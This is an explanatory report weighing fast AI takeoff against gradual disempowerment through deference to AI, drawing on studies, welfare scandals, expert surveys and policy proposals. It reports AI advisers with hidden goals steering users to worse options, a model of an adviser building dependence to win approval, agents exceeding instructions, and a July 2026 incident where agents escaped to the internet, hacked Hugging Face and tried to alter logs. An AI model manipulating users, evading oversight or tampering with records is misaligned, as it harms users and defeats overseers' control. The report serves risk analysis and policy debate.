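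The analysts who used AI also worked faster, typically finishing in 65 minutes instead of 90, and made fewer serious mistakes. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had severe flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Banning the agent would probably have brought back many of those flaws.

The bigger danger comes when many people use the same agent, as with the lenders that all refuse the same applicant. Most analysts would then choose the same method, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. The researchers suggest that agents present the best arguments for both options or ask for the user's view first.

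### Whether people catch bad advice

The farming trial had no wrong option to catch. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues that did test bad advice. The researchers gave 233 people everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three worse ones. In some of the shopping problems, one of the worse options was a product that didn't exist.

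Some of the AI advisers had a hidden goal of steering people towards a worse option, and they raised the odds of people preferring that option about five- to eightfold. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial problems, 87% of participants still called one kind of these advisers helpful, and 79% said the same of another kind that also used known persuasion techniques. The problems were imaginary, so participants had less reason to check the advice than they would have with their own money at stake.

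Expertise can help when there is a mistake to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less. An employer who mainly counts finished work would reward the people who check least.

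In the farming trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably made people defer less to the agent. Knowing the subject well helps people spot an error, but it does less to keep them from deferring when the agent's suggestion is reasonable.

Companies often try to keep people in charge by making agents ask for approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who receive many such requests may pay less and less attention to them. If so, people who approved a thousand requests might have been deferring to the agents rather than making each decision themselves.

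### Deference in everyday conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for deference outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer chatbot from about a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as ordinary programming help, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

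The ratings covered three ways a conversation might weaken someone's own judgement. The rates for the severe cases come from Anthropic's summary:

| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | How common |
|---|---|---:|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI on moral questions | 1 in 2,100 |
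| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's judgement, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Even at the lower rate for severe cases, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could seriously distort someone's beliefs.

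These figures describe the possible effects of a conversation, and evidence of actual effects was rarer. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote, then regretted it and said "it wasn't me". The true numbers may be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always report it to the chatbot.

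Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Their ratings fell below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. But people who had adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would miss some of the worst cases.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation. The people giving ratings may have changed, though. As models make fewer simple mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations could make up a larger share of the ratings without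 becoming more common overall.

The study covers only one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it doesn't show whether someone who asked for a script in December could still write their own message in March. It also doesn't count lost skills as disempowerment unless people need them to understand the world or act on their values. For example, losing the ability to navigate by the stars wouldn't count for someone who has GPS. The results are therefore evidence that people defer to AI, but they reveal little about whether people can go back to deciding for themselves. The closest evidence on that question is severe dependence, such as a user who can't get through the day without the AI, which appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

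### An adviser whose influence grows

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models how occasional deference could become a habit. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone.

In the model, *ε* is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

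*ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)*

where *η* is how much a message increases reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. If *η* is 0.01 and reliance never fades, someone who starts out ignoring the advice follows it 1% of the time after one round and 63% of the time after 100.

An adviser could come to encourage this without anyone intending it. Suppose developers reward it for user approval, and people who rely on it more also approve of it more. In the paper's numerical example, a message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so it costs 0.1 points of approval now. It then brings in an extra 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, the gain from sending such a message at the start is

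*0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097*

which is less than the cost. With 16 rounds the gain is about 0.102, so building reliance now pays. The same adviser, with the same reward, would therefore just be helpful in a short session and start building dependence in one that is a single round longer. If the relationship had no end, the best strategy would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed the advice about 47% of the time.

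A safety test before launch could miss this, because the adviser has little influence at the start. Erasing its memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes decisions the person has already made on bad advice, and both make the adviser less useful.

It isn't clear how well the model describes real chatbots. The high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found are consistent with its assumption about approval. But they also tested a scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, and choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. Training of this kind may therefore do little to encourage or prevent dependence.

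The mathematical model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own instead of deferring to it. For example, a driver who sees an odd turn in the directions might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

### Agents that act through a user's accounts

New personal assistants can act for users as well as advise them. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News) mentions Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Dots. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whatever accounts a user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA,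 October 2026).

Those accounts are evidence that people use agents, but not necessarily that they defer to them. An agent that orders the printer ink its owner asked for has made no important decision. If it chooses its owner's insurance and the owner never looks at the alternatives, the owner is deferring to it. The companies haven't published how often each of these happens, or how often users overrule their agents.

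Several AI agents went beyond their instructions in 2026, so users can't assume that an agent will do only what they asked. Most users can still disconnect an agent in a minute. This lets them make future decisions themselves, but it may not recover money the agent has spent or recall an email it has sent.

### Two welfare systems that governments had to reverse

Governments deferred to machines long before today's chatbots. In 2015 Australia began automating its search for welfare overpayments, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

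Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income in the second half. The software would spread their earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculate a debt they didn't owe.

Before Robodebt, staff had investigated such mismatches. Under the scheme, which a royal commission later called "crude and cruel", recipients had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. They could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but the government kept using the method for everyone else. It did not concede that a debt based on averaging was unlawful until 2019, when one recipient took the government to the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to repay about A$720 million to more than 370,000 people.

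The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to decide which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that the system gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. The officials who reviewed a claim couldn't see why the system had given it a high score.

The system selected parents for investigation, but people did much of the harm afterwards. Officials applied the law so strictly that a small mistake on a form could force parents to repay tens of thousands of euros. Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading until 2019. Journalists and members of parliament exposed what had happened, and the government resigned in January 2021. It promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, though many waited years for a full settlement.

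Both governments deferred to a system they could still switch off. Courts, journalists and politicians could recognise an unlawful debt or an unfair accusation without the software. Reversing the decisions still took years and couldn't repair all the harm. Reversing them would be harder if courts and newspapers also relied on AI to judge whether a decision was wrong, which is the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

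### Decisions about force

Military delegation is harder to measure because armies keep most of it secret. US Defense Department policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean a person must approve each target.

In 2024, +972 Magazine reported in *"Lavender"* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers' account is right, they sometimes deferred to an AI system when deciding whom to kill. The army could stop using the system at any time, though it could not undo a mistaken strike.

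## Which danger comes first, and how each affects the other

Companies and governments already let AI settle some decisions, though people can still take back most of them. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, but probably not enough for the speedup to sustain itself yet. Both dangers have therefore begun in a loose sense, but neither has become irreversible.

### Start, point of no return and likelihood

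Governments began delegating decisions to automated systems before AI began doing much AI research by itself. The Dutch tax authority's system dates from 2013 and Robodebt from 2015, while AI did hardly any of Anthropic's research on its own until the spring of 2026. The two welfare schemes may have been isolated mistakes, though, in which case the start of gradual disempowerment is harder to date.

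The points of no return could come in the opposite order. If AI takes over all AI research at the end of 2027, and progress then accelerates as in the worked example by Chan and colleagues, AI research would be going ten times as fast by the middle of 2029. Gradual disempowerment would probably take much longer. Even in Sahoo's simulations, which aren't forecasts, governments take at least 15 years to lose the skills they depend on.

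Someone who thinks the returns to research effort are below 1 should expect no intelligence explosion, and so regard delegation to AI as the nearer danger, even if the harm takes until 2060.

Superhuman AI might also exist for some time before anyone loses control. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could far surpass people at mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them at everything else. Even an AI that was better at everything would have to wait for experiments, special materials and official permits. These delays could give people months or years to act after a takeoff.

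Nobody has estimated the chances of the two dangers on the same terms, and the reasons for doubting each one are different. A catastrophic takeoff requires an intelligence explosion, and then either AI with harmful aims or people who use AI to seize power. Gradual disempowerment requires no technical surprise, but people would have to keep missing chances to stop it for decades. An engineer may know a lot about how likely a takeoff is and very little about whether people would miss those chances.

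### Warning and reversal

A fast takeoff would leave less time to respond than a gradual loss of control. The first signs would also appear inside AI companies, which use their newest systems before selling them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. In their worked example, even the first six months wouldn't look like an explosion.

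Gradual loss of control gives decades of warning, but the signs are easy to explain away. If young programmers find fewer jobs, the cause may be interest rates, and if analysts keep agreeing with an AI, it may be because the AI is right. A parliament could therefore have 20 years to act without it ever seeming urgent.

A takeoff would probably be harder to undo than a gradual loss of control, because AI systems can copy themselves and people can't recall every copy. Chan and colleagues worry about systems that spread beyond their operators' computers and form lasting networks. They cite an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate hacking tests. The agents set up a makeshift message board to work together, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

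OpenAI could still shut those agents down. But Conficker, a computer worm with no intelligence, appeared in 2008 and was still infecting machines more than ten years later.

People can reverse delegation for much longer, but it gets harder over time. Australia stopped using Robodebt's calculation after about four years and repaid the money. A country that had lost nearly all its loan officers could train new ones in about 12 years, if nobody stopped it. Time therefore helps with gradual loss of control only if people use it before going back becomes too hard.

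### Delegation as the nearer danger

The main reason to put delegation first, given by Kulveit and colleagues, is that it doesn't require AI to improve suddenly. The imaginary lender could go through every stage with today's AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar ranking by arguing that if AI spreads slowly, harms such as inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy matter far more than a sudden catastrophe.

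These writers disagree about the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, so they support the claim that slow social harms are nearer, but not that humanity will permanently lose its influence. Their ranking also depends on there being no intelligence explosion. If AI research accelerated tenfold by 2029, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and banks would have much less effect on which danger comes first.

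### Takeoff as the nearer danger

Christiano, who made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He wants developers to pause until they are much better at securing their systems and at alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also puts takeoff first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They think companies aren't on course to align such a system, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. A company that used a misaligned AI researcher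 to build more advanced AIs would have even less chance of correcting the misalignment.

The forecast about AI research could be right and the warning about takeover still wrong. AI could automate AI research in 2027 and still do what people ask, or progress could stall soon afterwards. Lifland and colleagues mostly give evidence about how soon AI will be able to do the research, and much less about whether that AI would try to seize power or could succeed.

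### Both dangers as one process

Chan and colleagues' account explains how each danger could contribute to the other, though they don't call the two one process. Automating AI research is itself a form of delegation. As people do less of the work, they lose the chance to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. The imaginary lender lost its expertise over ten years as loan officers left. An AI company could lose its expertise much faster, because knowledge of how the newest model works may be out of date within months. A system with harmful aims could then influence the training of its successors while the staff approved work they no longer understood.

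A takeoff would also force other organisations to delegate to AI quickly, because they would need it just to keep up. If AI packed ten years of advances into one, a health ministry would have a year to deal with a decade's worth of new drugs and new ways to make dangerous viruses. AI might design vaccines as quickly as it designs viruses, but Chan and colleagues note that people have to manufacture and give vaccines one dose at a time, while viruses spread by themselves.

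Chan and colleagues therefore recommend finding safe ways to bring AI into policymaking, so that governments can respond faster. This is sensible advice for a fast takeoff, but following it could also make officials dependent on AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about superhuman AI, has two endings. In one, people spread a misaligned system through the government and the army, which gives it the power it needs to take over later.

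Earlier delegation could also make a takeoff harder to stop. To stop one, somebody has to notice the acceleration, order the company to halt and make sure it obeys. A regulator that relied on AI companies for its experts, and on their systems for its analysis, would be bad at all three. Chan and colleagues add that automating the work of the state lets someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

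Delegation might also have the opposite effect. If layoffs or another scandal like Robodebt caused the backlash that Jedlička expects, governments might restrict AI before an explosion began.

The two dangers share causes, but either can occur without the other. Lenders and ministries could hand over decisions to AI for 50 years without a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff could begin inside one company while most of the world's judges, officers and managers still made their own decisions. Looking for shared remedies makes sense, but a single forecast for both dangers would hide the large difference in how much time they leave to respond.

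### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 people who work on AI risk, from 37 countries, about 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds.

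The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

No risk on the list matches either danger exactly. The two closest to an AI takeover are AI with dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and the second about 17%. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimates fell to 12% and 9%.

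The closest match to gradual disempowerment on the list is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes handing key decisions to AI. The experts gave it, like every other risk on the list, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions.

A related risk, relying too much on AI and using it unsafely, ranked only 20th by severity but 8th when experts named the three risks that worried them most. This may be partly because everyone was asked about their top worries, while only people who claimed expertise rated severity. The experts may also have worried about harms that are hard to express in deaths or dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may suit security threats better than slow social change.

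The five-year limit makes the study a poor test of which danger is worse. A process that became irreversible in 2045 would score low, however terrible it was. The $100 billion threshold is also far below a permanent loss of human control, since a very destructive cyberattack could reach it. The experts were specialists without a record of accurate forecasts, and such people tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than the best general forecasters do. Those who volunteer for a study of AI risk may also be unusually worried. The answers predate the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and that acceleration might have raised the figures for dangerous capabilities.

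The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, reviews research instead of polling experts. More than 100 specialists wrote it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by over 30 countries. It defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report concluded that AI systems then lacked the abilities this would require but were getting better at some of them, such as working without supervision. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

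The report discusses reliance on AI separately from loss of control, as a risk to human autonomy. It describes early evidence that AI can weaken critical thinking and that people trust its answers too readily. The 2025 edition connected the two subjects more closely by distinguishing "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work against people's control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising them. Neither edition says which would come first.

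### How the dated forecasts have done

*AI 2027* is the best-known dated forecast of a takeoff. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Members of the group have changed their forecasts several times since:

| Date of forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI takes over all programming in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Lifland) |
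| April 2026 | AI takes over all programming in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | An even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. Where they could measure it, AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. For example, they had expected the best score on a programming test to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had predicted.

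At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it even later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because of slower growth in computing power and staff.

The forecasts then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed this to METR's newer time horizons and the unexpected quality of Claude Opus 4.6. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

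The November revision came mainly from METR's investigation of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend without further acceleration gave July or September 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's result, gave February 2027. Extending engineers' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028.

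Several of these methods use figures from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic's overall speed-up is also only 1.3 times. If that were the true figure, and AI were responsible for 80% of the gain, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and the forecasts should have moved much less. Kokotajlo's April revision had already moved his date for automated programming by more than a year after three months of news. The exact dates are therefore much less reliable than the direction in which they moved.

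Other forecasters have erred in both directions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best score on the same programming test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half what it was.

Test scores and revenue don't measure loss of control, though, and nobody can check a forecast of loss of control in advance. Gradual disempowerment doesn't yet have a comparable record of forecasts. Someone could start one by predicting, for example, what share of lenders in 2030 will still be able to process a day's applications without AI.

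### Whether one danger distracts from the other

People who study AI's present harms have often complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from their work. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

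That is good evidence about how the public reacts to headlines, but lawmakers are less able to act on several worries at once, because a parliament may pass only one major AI law in several years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. All five apply to the companies that build AI, so a country could adopt them all without changing anything at the imaginary lender.

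The two dangers compete for attention, but they don't have to, because one law can cover both. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and also places duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

A different objection is that talk of gradual loss of control makes people tolerate unlimited development. If control is lost through thousands of small decisions, no single new model looks like the one to stop. The obvious remedies are audits, appeals and retraining, and developers can keep building more powerful AI while governments work on them. If a fast takeoff then begins, governments will have prepared for the wrong danger.

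Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can build AI, but that is because they doubt that a takeoff will happen, so they aren't a good example. Kulveit and colleagues' argument supports limiting AI's development as well as its use, because every improvement lets AI replace people in more roles. The objection is still plausible as a prediction about politics, because governments often choose the remedy that upsets the fewest companies.

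### Which responses help

Four kinds of response come up repeatedly, and they help in different ways:

| Response | Against a fast takeoff | Against gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on pretraining loss | Could slow AI progress | Buy time, but leave existing AI in use |
| Reporting how much AI R&D is automated | Gives earlier warning | Shows what one industry has handed over |
| Measuring human influence | Helps little directly | Shows which decisions people can still take back |
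| Rights to contest automated decisions | Help little directly | Correct mistakes and keep human reviewers in practice |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for going lower is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects important new abilities when OpenAI's pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

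The same average loss per token can mean different things at different companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. A model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,820 has an average of 0.50 and seems far more advanced. Companies could avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

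A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Because pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training, a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that this concerns Anthropic, since reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies,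 which Ivanov isn't sure of, a year's worth of progress would take about two years under a limit.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Companies could keep inventing better training methods without using them, then use them all at once. A thief could do the same with stolen methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people time to improve safety, but they would also limit research on pretraining methods.

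People who want slower AI progress disagree about whether to pause it altogether. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He would rather set speed limits and coordinate with China while keeping export controls on chips.

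Limits on new models do little about AI that companies already have. A lender could keep replacing loan officers with AI during a pause, though a regulator would have more time to write rules before a more capable system arrived.

Reporting on AI research helps more directly with both dangers, because it would show whether an intelligence explosion was starting and whether people still supervised the research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and how AI is involved in important decisions. Outside auditors could check the reports or work inside the companies. Anthropic has begun working with such auditors.

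Chan and colleagues also propose ways to act on a warning, such as pausing particular research in a data centre or testing AI on computers with no outside connection. They want governments to prepare these powers in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. But a government could use the same powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Concentrating control of AI like this could leave citizens with less influence, even if it prevented a takeoff.

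Governments would need to measure whether people outside AI companies can still make decisions without AI. They could start by measuring AI's role in major corporate decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A more direct test would be to turn off a lender's AI for a day and see how many loan applications its staff could handle.

Rights to contest decisions protect people only one case at a time. Under the European Union's data protection law, someone who receives a fully automated decision with serious effects can usually ask a person to review it. In the Robodebt case, some recipients won their appeals, but the government went on using the same calculation. Chan and colleagues also propose giving citizens' groups access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses. That would make challenges cheaper, but courts would still need to be able to judge them without simply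 trusting another AI.

Governments could prepare for both dangers by employing people who understand AI and can work without it. These people could check a company's claim that its research is safe, and tell a ministry when its staff have stopped making decisions. They are much easier to hire and train before either danger becomes urgent.

### Preparing first for the less likely danger

A government that can't prepare for every danger at once can be wrong to start with the more likely one, as an example with invented numbers shows.

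Suppose a takeoff has a 10% chance of causing people to lose control within ten years, spread evenly at 1 percentage point a year. Gradual delegation has a 40% chance of causing this, but not for at least 15 years. Preparing for a takeoff takes two years, and preparing for delegation takes five. Each preparation, once complete, halves the remaining risk, and the government has enough staff to work on only one at a time.

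If it starts with delegation, it finishes that work after five years and the work on takeoff after seven. The takeoff preparations then cover only the last three years of risk:

*40 ÷ 2 + 3 ÷ 2 = 21.5 percentage points of risk removed*

If it starts with takeoff, those preparations cover eight of the ten years. The work on delegation still finishes after seven years, well before the harm could become permanent:

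*40 ÷ 2 + 8 ÷ 2 = 24 percentage points of risk removed*

The government should therefore prepare for a takeoff first, although delegation is four times as likely to cause a loss of control. A takeoff could happen before the government is ready, while delegation leaves time to prepare for both dangers.

The example assumes that waiting doesn't make delegation harder to prevent. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute that, because they expect institutions to weaken as their reliance on AI grows. Starting with takeoff delays the work on delegation by two years and gains 2.5 percentage points. If each year of delay made that work less effective by more than 1.25 points, the government should start with delegation instead. Nobody has measured how quickly the chance to reverse delegation is disappearing, so a real government would have to guess.
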